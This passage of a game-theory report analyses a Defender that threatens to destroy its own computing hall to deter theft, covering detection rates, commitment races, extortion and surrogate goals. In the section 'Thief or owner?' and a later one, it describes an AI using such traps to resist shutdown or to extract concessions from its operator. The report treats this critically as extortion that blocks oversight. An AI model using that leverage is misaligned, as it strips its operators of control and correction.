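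This reasoning can fail if everyone knows how many attacks there will be. In the last attack, the Defender has no future reputation to protect, so it doesn't carry out the threat. The Attacker will therefore ignore that threat whatever happened before. This removes the Defender's reason to burn a hall in the second-to-last attack, and so on back to the first. Omohundro's slides describe the same problem in repeated games where two players can cooperate or cheat.

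According to the slides, however, a player may not cheat in the last round if the memory and computation needed to count the rounds are worth more than the gain from cheating. This is unlikely to help the Defender, because 9.5 units is probably worth far more than the resources a counter needs. Reputation works better if nobody knows which attack will be the last.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that reputation works as a commitment device only if players are patient and monitoring is accurate. Other agents can easily see that a hall has burnt down, but may not notice that its owner secretly accepted a late offer. A Defender with only one hall may also not be around to benefit from its reputation if it burns the machines it runs on, unless it has copies or allies elsewhere that make the same threat.

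### Programs that others can read

Software agents may be able to show each other the programs that will make their decisions. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers a prisoner's dilemma in which two computer users each decide whether to share resources such as disk space. Both would be better off if both shared than if neither did. But each would do best by keeping their own space private while using the other's, so in an ordinary one-off game neither shares.

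In Tennenholtz's model, the users submit programs that can read each other before acting. Suppose both submit the same program, which shares if the other program is identical to it and otherwise does not. The programs match, so both users share. If one user submits a different program to cheat, the other user's program detects the difference and does not share. Neither user can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

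More generally, programs can support any possible outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. In the game over the hall, the Attacker can secure 0 by staying away, and the Defender can secure 10 by doing nothing when attacked. Programs can therefore support both peace, which gives the Attacker 0 and the Defender 100, and robbery, which gives them 85 and 10 (own application). Readable programs make deterrence possible but do not guarantee it, particularly if the Attacker makes a rival commitment.

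The Defender can use a simpler program than Tennenholtz's because it acts after it sees an attack. The program only needs an instruction to destroy 95% of the hall if an attack begins. The Attacker has to be sure that the program will do this, but no general method can predict what every possible program will do.

In his slides, Omohundro suggests adding a proof. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each side supplies a program together with a proof that it will cooperate if the other does. Each program checks the other's proof and then acts. Checking takes little computation, so a weak agent could verify a much stronger one's promise. Omohundro imagines agents using such proofs to establish a wider peace, with shared infrastructure, guaranteed rights and provable limits on surveillance. The Defender could use the same method to prove that its program would carry out the threat.

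An agreement between programs can fail for trivial reasons if it depends on their code being identical. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two agents with the same strategy would refuse to cooperate if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. Researchers have developed two more robust approaches.

One approach relies on proofs about behaviour. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program called DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each needs to prove what the other will do, which seems circular.

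In the other approach, programs simulate their opponents, so they respond the same way to any two opponents that behave identically. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study such programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Some of these programs have a small chance of acting without simulating the opponent, which prevents an endless chain of simulations.

An Attacker may be able to inspect only part of the Defender's program. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. If these probabilities are uninformative, the game is the same as the original one. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs could sustain more cooperation when transparency was greater. A Defender might likewise benefit from revealing more of its code, but this could also show the Attacker how to disable the traps.

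Greater transparency can do harm. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ability to simulate others made everyone worse off by enabling new threats. It also cites experiments in which language-model agents used readable programs both to cooperate and to deceive.

*Conditional Recall* points out that an agent may change its code after others have inspected it. A Defender could show the Attacker a program that would burn the hall, then replace it with one that would not. Even a program that cannot be changed can carry out the threat only if the wiring works and the explosives are real. To be convinced, the Attacker would have to inspect the hall too, and the Defender would have to allow that.

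## What the threat costs when detection is imperfect

A threat that always works never has to be carried out, so the agent making it loses nothing, however destructive the threat is. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) contrasts threats with promises: someone who promises more than necessary has to deliver the excess if the promise works, whereas an excessive threat that works is merely superfluous. If the alarm were perfect and the Attacker knew about it, the Defender could put traps on the whole hall and never lose a battery.

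Real alarms miss some intrusions, which weakens the threat, and they go off when nothing is wrong, which makes it costly.

### Attacks that nobody notices

Let q be the chance that the Defender detects a real attack in time to carry out its threat. A successful Attacker then finds a share d of the hall ruined with probability q, and everything intact with probability 1 − q. On average it captures (1 − qd)R, so an attack does not pay when

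p(1 − qd)R ≤ c.

Suppose the Defender destroys everything when it detects an attack, but detects only 80% of attacks (this report's own example). With R = 100 and p = 0.9, the Attacker expects to capture 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18 units. The Attacker still gains on average if attacking uses up 5 units, but loses if it uses up 20.

Even a threat to destroy the whole hall deters an attack only if the detection rate is at least 1 − c/(pR), which is 94% for the 5-unit attack. The table shows the smallest share of the hall the Defender must threaten to destroy at several detection rates.

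| Detection rate (q) | c = 5 | c = 20 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | 78% | 56% |
| 95% | 99% | 82% | 58% |
| 80% | impossible | 97% | 69% |
| 60% | impossible | impossible | 93% |

An alarm too weak to deter theft fully can still help in bargaining. In Shulman's deal, the most the Defender can keep becomes qdR + c, so 80% detection lowers it from 30 units to 25.

The Defender may also overestimate q if it counts all attacks, because q should be the detection rate among attacks that would otherwise succeed. Suppose half of all attacks fail, and the alarm catches all of these but only 60% of the others. The Defender would record a detection rate of 80%, while an Attacker that got in would have a 40% chance of finding everything intact. Some attacks go unnoticed for a long time. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, give the example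 of Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility malfunction for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage, and European security researchers eventually found the worm.

A Defender that retaliates has to identify the thief, but one that ruins its own resources does not. Baliga and colleagues model a defender who faces several possible attackers and wants to punish only the guilty one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it also becomes the main suspect, so the others attack more too because they are less likely to be blamed. The Defender of the hall avoids this problem because a burnt processor is worthless to every thief, so it only needs to know that a theft is under way.

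### Alarms without an attack

Let f be the chance per year of a false alarm. Each false alarm destroys dR units that nobody was trying to take, so the Defender loses fdR units a year on average.

Suppose that, without traps, an Attacker would come once every ten years on average and win nine times in ten (own example). If the Defender rebuilt its 100-unit hall after each loss, it would lose an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 units a year to theft. With traps that deter every attack but destroy the whole hall in a false alarm, it would instead lose an average of 100f units a year, where f is the yearly chance of a false alarm. The traps are therefore worth arming only if f is below 9%. Even if f is 5%, the hall has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten years.

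The limit on f, the chance of a false alarm, depends on how often attacks would otherwise happen. It is 0.9% if an Attacker would come only once a century, and 90% if robbery were certain this year. Traps therefore suit a Defender in immediate danger much better than one guarding against a remote possibility.

Schelling's main reason for keeping threats moderate is that they may fail. The threatener may have misjudged the opponent, the message may not arrive, or the opponent may be unable to comply. That risk matters less for the hall. If robbery is otherwise certain, Schelling's formula makes the threat worthwhile as long as it has about a one-in-ten chance of working (own calculation). In the two-move game, destroying 95% of the hall during a real attack left the Defender only 9.5 units worse off, but the Defender loses 95 units if it does so on a false alarm.

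Successful deterrence also makes each alarm more likely to be false. Suppose the alarm detects 80% of attacks and has a 5% chance per year of going off by mistake. If an Attacker comes once every ten years, about 62% of alarms are real. If the threat reduces that to once a century, about 14% are real. A Defender that could still choose would then have good reason to ignore the alarm, and an Attacker could count on this. An automatic trigger solves that problem, but it also burns the hall after every false alarm.

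Baliga and colleagues find a similar tension in their model. Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, and so does committing in advance to a policy of retaliation. But the best policy does not increase retaliation after every signal, and may reduce it when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Seeking too much certainty can also backfire. In the hall, for example, an Attacker that left only weak evidence would be safe if the Defender always waited for conclusive proof.

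Someone who wants the hall destroyed could also cause a false alarm on purpose. With traps in place, a rival only has to imitate a break-in, rather than break in and wreck the machines itself. A blackmailer could likewise demand payment for not setting off the alarm.

Designers of some existing devices have accepted the risk that the device will destroy its contents by mistake. *Operational Management Manual for the CEX7* (Smith, Arnold and Kisley, 2021) describes an IBM card that holds cryptographic keys for payment systems. The card erases itself within 100 nanoseconds if someone disturbs its protective mesh. It also erases itself if the temperature or voltage becomes extreme, or if it loses both external and battery power. Afterwards it can only run diagnostics. An owner with copies of the keys elsewhere loses only one card this way, whereas the Defender would lose a hall.

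### When the owner can undo the damage

If the Defender scrambles its resources with a key, it can restore them after a false alarm and lose only r units, including the work lost while the hall is locked. With r = 0.1, it would take 90 false alarms a year for these losses to match the 9 units the Defender would otherwise lose to theft. With r = 1, it would take nine (own example).

Being able to undo mistakes also makes the threat stronger. A more sensitive alarm catches more real attacks but also raises more false alarms. A Defender that can undo its response to a false alarm loses less by using the more sensitive alarm, so it can get closer to the 94% detection rate needed to deter the 5-unit attack.

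The advantage depends on having the key. Suppose that after one false alarm in 100, the Defender finds it has lost the key to the 95% of the hall it scrambled. This adds 0.95 units to the average loss from a false alarm, almost ten times the 0.1 units that an ordinary restoration takes.

An everyday example is BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption system, which can demand a 48-digit recovery key when it detects hardware or firmware changes that might mean tampering. Microsoft's *April 14, 2026—KB5083769* (2026) warned that a routine update could cause some machines with an unusual configuration to ask for the key. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 no longer triggers BitLocker recovery screen* (2026), an update in May fixed the problem, but most users do not know that BitLocker is on by default, and anyone who cannot enter the key stays locked out. Neowin's *Microsoft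 confirms PCs boot into BitLocker recovery after the latest Windows updates* (2025) describes an earlier episode, notes that such bugs are quite frequent, and adds that people who had their key did not appear to lose any data.

Cash boxes use a related method that needs no secret key. The National Bank of Belgium's *What is an anti-theft device, or intelligent banknote neutralisation system (IBNS)?* describes devices that detect an attack and stain banknotes with permanent ink, or glue them together, to make them worthless if stolen. However, under a European Central Bank decision (2013), businesses that handle cash can exchange notes stained by accident for a fee of 10 cents per note. For a box of 50-euro notes, a false alarm therefore costs 0.2% of the contents and requires some paperwork. The European Central Bank says the fee is partly meant to encourage proper handling of the devices.

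### The smallest threat that works

An efficient threat deters while destroying as little as possible in expectation, false alarms included. For a given alarm, this means choosing the smallest share that satisfies the detection condition:

d = (1 − c/(pR)) / q.

The Defender also has to choose how sensitive its alarm should be. Suppose one alarm detects 98% of attacks and has a 6% chance per year of going off by mistake, while a less sensitive one detects 90% and has a 1% chance per year of doing so (own example).

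| Attacker's cost | Alarm | Smallest share to destroy | Yearly loss to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Sensitive | 79% | 4.8 |
| 20 | Calm | 86% | 0.9 |
| 5 | Sensitive | 96% | 5.8 |
| 5 | Calm | Cannot deter | – |

The calm alarm is much better against the 20-unit attack, even though it has to trigger a larger explosion, but only the sensitive alarm works against the 5-unit attack. So ordinary security that raises the cost of an attack from 5 units to 20 would let the Defender switch to the calm alarm and save almost 5 units a year. It would also make some attacks fail.

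The Defender will not know p, c and R exactly. If an attack uses up 4 units rather than the 5 it assumes, it needs to threaten almost 96% of the hall even with perfect detection, and a threat of 94% fails. A margin of safety loses little when false alarms are rare. With the calm alarm, threatening an additional percentage point of the hall loses the Defender 0.01 units a year. If undeterred theft would lose it 9 units, the extra point is worthwhile when it raises the chance of deterrence by just over 0.1 percentage points.

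The Defender can do better still by choosing carefully what to destroy. Deterrence depends only on how much the Attacker values the resources, but in a false alarm the Defender loses what they are worth to itself. Trained model weights with a backup in another city are therefore a good choice, because erasing the local copy denies the Attacker something valuable while the Defender loses little.

### Random and graduated threats

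If a resource is hard to divide and the Defender can only burn all of it, the Defender can make the threat smaller by making it uncertain. In Schelling's example, someone who has a grenade but would prefer tear gas could threaten a suitable percentage chance of setting the grenade off. With perfect detection and the hall's original figures, the Defender would need to threaten at least a 94% chance of total destruction, the same as the share it would have to destroy for certain.

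Schelling points out that lowering the probability of punishment, as a lottery does, reduces the expected harm to both sides in the same proportion, while making the punishment smaller, as a partial threat does, need not. A Defender that can choose which resources to burn should therefore prefer a partial threat.

Chance has another use in what Schelling calls "the threat that leaves something to chance", where the final outcome is partly outside the threatener's control. The Soviet Union might have doubted that the United States would deliberately start a nuclear war over a minor act of aggression, but it still had reason to fear that a crisis would escalate out of control. Such a threat can be believable even when nobody would choose to carry it out. It also stays more believable than an ordinary threat after it fails to deter someone. If an aggressor goes ahead and nothing happens, it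 learns little about the danger of trying again, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

The person making the threat has to share the risk, though. Schelling imagines a driver whose passenger pulls a gun. The driver speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the passenger throws the gun out the window. The threat becomes real only when the car is going dangerously fast, so the driver must be willing to run that risk until the passenger gives in.

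Schelling suggested comparing American forces in Europe to a series of tripwires, each more likely than the last to set off a major war. The Defender could arrange its traps the same way (own example). Suppose an intruder has to cross three wires with a 5%, a 50% and a 90% chance of destroying the whole hall. It would cross all three without an explosion less than 5% of the time, so an attack that would otherwise win nine times in ten would bring it about 4.3 units on average, less than the 5 it uses up. But a harmless fault would usually trip only the first wire. If this happened once every five years, the Defender would lose an average of 1 unit a year. It would lose 20 a year if the first wire always destroyed the whole hall.

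The Defender can also match its response to the severity of the event without using chance. Thales' *Tamper Events* describes a security module that logs a warning when it gets slightly too hot or cold, and clears the warning once the temperature returns to normal. If the temperature becomes extreme or someone opens the case, the module stops working, and by default only its security officer can clear the alarm. It also deletes its contents if the owner has turned on that option, which is off by default. Removing the battery or letting it run down deletes the contents whatever the settings.

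### Thefts too small to set off the trap

An Attacker can also stay below the limit that sets off the traps by stealing the use of a few processors at a time. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, compares this tactic to a child told not to go into the water. The child dangles bare feet from the bank, then stands up, then wades, and is soon swimming out of sight.

*Salami Tactics* (2021) uses a formal model to identify five conditions that make small, repeated seizures attractive to a state:

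- Retaliation would be costly for the victim.
- The victim is unlikely to be able to reverse the seizure.
- The seizure itself takes little effort.
- The aggressor can calm the victim's fear of further seizures.
- The first seizure opens the way to more.

The hall meets all five. Burning it would cost the Defender almost everything, nobody can give back processing time that a thief has used, and a skilled intruder needs little effort to take a small amount. The Attacker can blame a scheduling error and come back next month. *Salami Tactics* also cites research by Dan Altman, who found that since the First World War states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by taking it as by making threats.

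An Attacker can get away with repeated small thefts because the Defender will not burn 100 units over a loss of 1. An Attacker that takes 1 unit a month gets 12 a year, more than the 9 a year that the Defender would lose to outright robbery if it had no traps. Schwarz and Sonin describe a manager with the same difficulty. If the manager can only punish a worker by firing them, the worker only has to put in enough effort to make firing not quite worthwhile. A manager who can impose small penalties gets more work done.

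Burning the hall would also be a poor deterrent to this kind of theft. It would prevent future thefts, but the Attacker would keep what it had already gained. An Attacker that never stole would have no future thefts to lose, so the threat gives it no reason to hold back. The Defender needs another way to make each theft unprofitable, such as better security or the loss of trade. If the Attacker stands to earn 10 units from trade with the Defender, and each theft carries a 10% chance of ending that trade, a theft of 1 unit brings no net gain (own example). The Defender can end the trade by shutting the Attacker out, without destroying anything.

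Lowering the trigger's limit would catch more small thefts, but also more harmless irregularities. Where limits are unclear, Schelling suggests a reputation for sometimes overreacting, like an occasional booby trap in a random place. A reversible lock could work this way with little harm. With an explosive, every minor fault would risk destroying the whole hall. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) faces a related problem. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that MAIM's red lines are unclear and that nobody can monitor them.

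### Thief or owner?

A false alarm can occur when nothing has happened, or when an authorized person opens a case, cuts the power or changes a password. Baliga and colleagues mention a case from before the 2018 US midterm elections, when the Democratic Party told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the party's own Michigan branch had hired to simulate a Russian attack.

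Legitimate interventions are probably far more common than thefts. Suppose human operators service, inspect or shut down the Defender's machines once a month, and the trigger mistakes 1% of these visits for an attack. These mistakes alone produce a 12% chance of a false alarm per year (own example), which is above the 9% limit for total destruction, so the trigger is not accurate enough.

If the Defender is an AI system running on someone else's machines, traps that deter theft would not only risk false alarms but also obstruct legitimate oversight. The condition p(1 − qd)R ≤ c applies to anyone who wants the hall, including its owner. An operator that tried to reclaim its own computers would face the same expected loss as a thief, and might leave them alone for the same reason. By Shulman's reasoning, an AI that could ruin a quarter of the hall could demand concessions worth up to 25 units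 for letting its operator switch it off.

Before anyone arms such a device, the rules must therefore establish who owns the resources, who may act for the owner, who can disarm the traps and who decides if these people disagree. The Defender cannot settle these questions alone, because an agent with a drive to protect itself has a motive to treat an unwelcome shutdown as an attack. A court cannot correct the decision afterwards if the traps have already destroyed the disputed resources. Even an AI that legally owned its hall, as Assadi proposes, would have to open it to someone with a valid court order.

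A device that stains banknotes to deter theft cannot identify who opened the cash box, so a central bank later decides who should get the money. After a robbery, only the victim can exchange the notes, and anyone whose ownership is in doubt has to prove it. If the bank suspects a crime, it keeps the notes as evidence. This works because the loss can be reversed and the bank is independent of both the thief and the owner. For a hall of computers, the closest equivalent would be scrambling them with a key that the rightful owner, or someone the owner trusts, holds outside the AI's control.

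An Attacker could steal the override code that lets the Defender disarm the traps. If the Attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining it, detection can be at most 95% effective, and the Defender must threaten to destroy 99% of the hall to deter the 5-unit attack. If the chance is 10%, even threatening to destroy the whole hall is not enough. The Defender would then have to protect the code better or make attacks require more resources, because removing the override would leave the Defender with no safe way in.

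## Should a rational attacker yield?

So far, only the Defender has made a binding commitment, and the Attacker has responded to it. But an Attacker with the same ability could commit to robbing the hall whatever the traps do. If it does this before the Defender arms the traps, arming them won't prevent the robbery and will only add to the Defender's losses.

### Two commitments that collide

The table gives the four combinations, using the original figures for the hall (own example). The first number in each cell is the Attacker's expected payoff, and the second is the Defender's.

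| | Attacker stays free to choose | Attacker binds itself to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defender leaves the traps off | 85, 10 | 85, 10 |
| Defender binds itself to destroy 95% | 0, 100 | −0.5, 0.5 |

A Defender that knows the Attacker is committed to attacking should leave the traps off, because it then ends up with 10 units instead of half a unit. If the Attacker finds the traps already armed, it should stay away, because gaining nothing is better than taking a small loss. Each does best by yielding to an opponent that has already committed, so each wants to commit first. The game resembles Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

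Neither agent may know whether the other will give way. Suppose the Attacker expects the Defender to arm the traps unless it learns of a prior commitment to attack. Committing then gains the Attacker 85 units if the Defender gives way and loses it half a unit if not, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the Defender giving way is above about 0.6%. The Defender, which expects 10 units if it gives way itself, should commit if the Attacker has more than about a 9.5% chance of backing down. Both conditions can easily hold at once, in which case both agents commit and the hall burns.

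The Attacker risks little by being stubborn because the Defender chose a threat that only just deters. If the traps covered the whole hall, a collision would lose the Attacker 5 units, and stubbornness would need about a 5.6% chance of working to be worthwhile, rather than 0.6%. If an attack used up 20 units instead of 5, the required chance would rise to about 18%, even with traps on only 95% of the hall. The smallest threat that deters an Attacker that responds to threats is therefore weak against one that is considering ignoring them.

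### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes a general danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options arose. Such agents are "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. Whichever of two such agents commits first can therefore largely control the other, so each has reason to commit as soon as possible. In Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

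An agent commits "first" if its opponent learns of the commitment while the opponent can still choose, even if the commitment was made later in time. This may give a weak Defender an odd advantage. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that when only one side can read the other, the worse predictor gains, because its opponent can see its commitments but it cannot see its opponent's. Baumann sees no obvious winner if both can simulate each other perfectly.

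Agents can also make commitments without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying, but define it by different standards of fair bargaining. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

Suppose two agents have 100 units of energy to divide, and one of them can store only 40 (own example). The Nash solution gives that agent 40 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same percentage of its maximum, about 71.4%, so it gives 28.6 units to the agent with the small store and 71.4 to the other. If the agent with the small store punishes anyone who offers it less than 40, and the other punishes anyone who demands more than 28.6, they fight over the 11.4-unit difference, and neither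 thinks it started the fight.

Kokotajlo argues that the race discourages even clever agents who see this coming from waiting. The agents would do better together if they learned more before committing, but each does better individually by committing early, when it knows less. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* has an optimistic title, but a note added in April 2025 acknowledges a potentially fatal flaw. It still claims that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between commitments from turning into a disaster.

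The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, gives a simple case in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because each needs some time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if the two are incompatible, but an opponent that knew of this promise would demand more. Each may therefore prefer to make its demand unconditional.

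Better technology for making promises does not remove this problem. Clifton (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, points out that agents will sometimes have to commit while uncertain about others' commitments, however credible their own are. More credibility could even increase the losses from conflict by encouraging agents to make more threats. Transparency can both help and hurt, according to the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and AI. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished, but a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver is watching.

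### What the power to commit is worth

Despite these dangers, the power to commit usually helps an agent when only one of two players has it. That player can commit to its strategy from an equilibrium of the original game. The other player's equilibrium strategy is still a best response, so the committed player can get its equilibrium payoff, and a different commitment may get it more.

The argument assumes that the other player sees the commitment and does not break ties spitefully. Traps on exactly 94.4% of the hall would leave the Attacker indifferent between robbing it and staying away, so the Defender in the example threatens 95%.

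The committed player may also need to be able to commit to choosing at random. Suppose the Attacker will rob one of two racks each night, and the Defender can monitor only one (own example). If the Defender has to commit to a particular rack, the Attacker always robs the other. Committing to a nightly coin toss instead lets the Defender stop half the robberies, the same share as with no commitment.

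Above all, the other player must still be free to respond. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies what happens when this condition fails. An "absolute" commitment is irrevocable and can depend on what the other players commit to. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain outside their creator's control, come close to this because other contracts can read them.

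Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the idea with the sealed letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. A letter ordering retaliation should deter an attack. But suppose the enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters order retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then provoke an attack. If Britain had committed first, it could have announced that it would order no retaliation if its enemies did the same, and would otherwise strike first. Its enemies would then have had reason to comply.

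For two players who see every earlier move, Landis and Schwartzbach use an algorithm that works backwards through the game and collects the outcomes the first committer can bring about. Where the other player has a choice, the first committer can steer it towards an outcome if it can threaten something worse on the other branch. Applied to the hall, the method gives a stark result (own application):

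- If the Defender commits first, it can use the fire to make the Attacker stay away. The Defender keeps 100 units and the Attacker gets nothing.
- If the Attacker commits first, it can bind itself to attack whatever the Defender commits to. The Defender leaves the traps off, and they expect 85 and 10 units.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if adding commitments in any order leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The hall game is not resilient. They also prove that a game that isn't resilient when some players can commit doesn't become resilient when more can. Giving every weak agent a commitment device would therefore not settle the dispute over the hall, because the result would still depend on the order in which the agents commit.

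Designers also cannot always recognise a vulnerable game. Landis and Schwartzbach examine two escrow systems, which hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete, and find only one resilient. In the other, a seller can commit to a program that forces the buyer to falsely deny receiving the goods and so lose a deposit. Checking resilience is easy for games with two players and perfect information, but computationally hard in general.

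### Defence or extortion?

One of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples closely resembles the hall. One agent has a coin and may give it to a second agent, which can then set off nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, the first agent keeps the coin because the threat is empty. If the second agent can commit itself to annihilation unless it receives the coin, it gets the coin. This commitment works like the Defender's traps, but the second agent uses it to take property rather than protect it.

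An Attacker might therefore adopt a policy of yielding to defence and refusing extortion, but it would need more than the payoffs to tell them apart. Baumann notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since both sides prefer a payment to having the threat carried out. Baumann distinguishes the two by comparing them with a "default option", which might be what an agent would do if it maximised its own utility. Trade makes both sides better off than the default, while extortion threatens to make the other side worse off than the default unless it hands something over. Retaliation also harms both sides, but only in response to an uncooperative or harmful act.

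The traps fit two of these definitions. Once an attack is under way, a Defender that cares only about resources would by default do nothing, and the Attacker would get 85 units. Threatening to burn the hall instead, to make the Attacker hold back, is extortion. But if robbery counts as a harmful act, burning the hall is retaliation.

A better baseline may be what each agent would have if the other did not exist. The Defender would have 100 units and the Attacker would have none of them. Successful traps leave both agents with those amounts, while robbery leaves the Defender with 10, so by this test the traps are a defence. The test works less well for resources that neither agent made. If two agents both want the sunlight falling on an empty plain, each would have all of it without the other, and each can call the other's claim extortion. They would first have to settle who owns the sunlight.

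The order of moves helps less than one might expect. The traps go off only after an intrusion, which sounds defensive, but the annihilation in the coin game also comes second. An Attacker that committed itself before the Defender set its traps could even claim that the traps are the aggression. A related test is whether the threat punishes an act or a failure to act. Baumann considers this a good approximation with exceptions, such as laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would not help by default, so such a law is technically extortion, yet most people benefit from it.

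Another test uses Schelling's distinction between a threat and a statement of what one would do anyway. This test cannot separate legitimate threats from illegitimate ones, because courts punish people partly to influence others.

However, a stubborn Attacker cares a great deal whether the fire is a threat or would happen regardless. Such an Attacker ignores threats because it reasons that if it never responds to them, nobody will have a reason to make them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a fire that would happen regardless. It also doesn't apply to a store that the Defender keeps scrambled all the time, which is useless to the Attacker without the Defender threatening any later act. Scrambling therefore avoids much of this dispute where it works, while a Defender that can only burn its hall has to hope that the Attacker yields.

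### When the same traps become extortion

The Defender could use the same explosives to get more than it started with. Suppose the hall also holds the only copy of a neighbour's data, worth 40 units to the neighbour (own example). The Defender demands 20 units and threatens to burn the hall otherwise. If the neighbour believes the threat and pays, the Defender ends up with 120 units and the neighbour with 20. The only change to the wiring is the trigger, which is now a refusal to pay instead of an intrusion.

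The threat to burn the hall in peacetime is much weaker than the original one. Baumann argues that extortion works well only if the threat harms its target much more than the threatener. In Baumann's example, Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, a ratio of 20 to 1. If the Defender destroys 95% during a robbery, it loses 9.5 units and deprives the Attacker of 85.5, a ratio of 9 to 1. If it burns the hall in peacetime, it loses 100 units and the neighbour loses only 40, a ratio of 0.4 to 1.

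The comparison changes if the agent expects to lose the hall anyway. An AI that runs on its operator's machines and faces a shutdown would lose little by destroying them, so its threat is about as strong as that of a Defender facing a thief. But the machines belong to the operator, so every unit the AI demands is extortion when measured against what the operator would have without the AI.

An agent that did not know which role it would have would have some reason to favour the policy of yielding only to defence. If it is equally likely to be the Attacker or the Defender, it expects (0 + 100)/2 = 50 units where attackers respect such traps, and (85 + 10)/2 = 47.5 where attackers ignore the traps and defenders have given up (own calculation). The difference is small because robbery mostly transfers resources and wastes only the 5 units spent on the attack. If both sides commit, the average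 is zero.

Baumann suggests that some agents might reason this way. An "updateless" agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it learned its position, and may refrain from extortion even when it could profit. An Attacker that reasons only from its present position already knows it is the strong one, so it would need another reason to refrain, such as the loss of trade or trust.

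### Keeping the threat and removing the damage

Two agents that cannot agree on who should yield may still be able to agree to make a collision less harmful. According to a history by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to do this in unpublished work in 2016. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) gave the first public account. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something important. In Baumann's example, Alice makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill her. She responds to this threat as she would have responded to a death threat, but if she refuses and the extortionist carries it out, she survives.

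Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) turned this into a more general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves no player worse off, however the players would have played the original. In their main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each delegates the decision to a representative.

Each representative can send an army to demand the desert, or use the army only to defend its own country. If both demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries could also leave their armies at home and send only their leaders to make demands. Two conflicting demands would then be worth 1 to each country, because there would be no war. But neither country dares to disarm alone, because a country with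 an army would exploit it.

The countries therefore give their representatives a joint instruction:

1. Each representative must leave the army at home, provided that the other country has given the same instruction.
2. Each must treat two conflicting demands as if they were worth −3, although they are really worth 1.

The representatives now face the same choices with the same apparent payoffs as before, so they should play in the same way. Where they would have ended up in a war, each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case the result is unchanged. The countries only had to accept that representatives do not choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. They did not have to agree on who deserved the desert or predict what their representatives would do.

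The more recent *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the players more ways to achieve this. They choose between symbolic moves, which a binding agreement translates into real actions and payments. In the paper's version of Chicken, a crash is worth −9 to each driver. Under the agreement, two symbolic "dares" lead to a lottery worth −2 to each driver, in which either they really crash or both swerve. Every other outcome improves or stays the same, and the payoffs keep their relative spacing, so daring is as tempting as before.

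They also find that commitments to destroy value can make such agreements possible where none existed. The new game must preserve the structure of the old one, and sometimes the only way to improve one player's result would improve the other's by too much. The second player can restore the balance by promising to destroy the excess, which helps avoid conflict without a threat from either player.

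### Why agents might refuse the improvement

The most serious difficulty appears in the hall example. Because the Defender is threatening the Attacker, the Attacker is the one who would need a surrogate goal. Its agent would learn to dislike some harmless event as much as the fire. But if the agent attacked anyway, the Attacker would capture an intact hall worth 85 units after costs. The Attacker would then have an incentive to make its agent more aggressive, and the Defender would have no reason to give up its real explosives.

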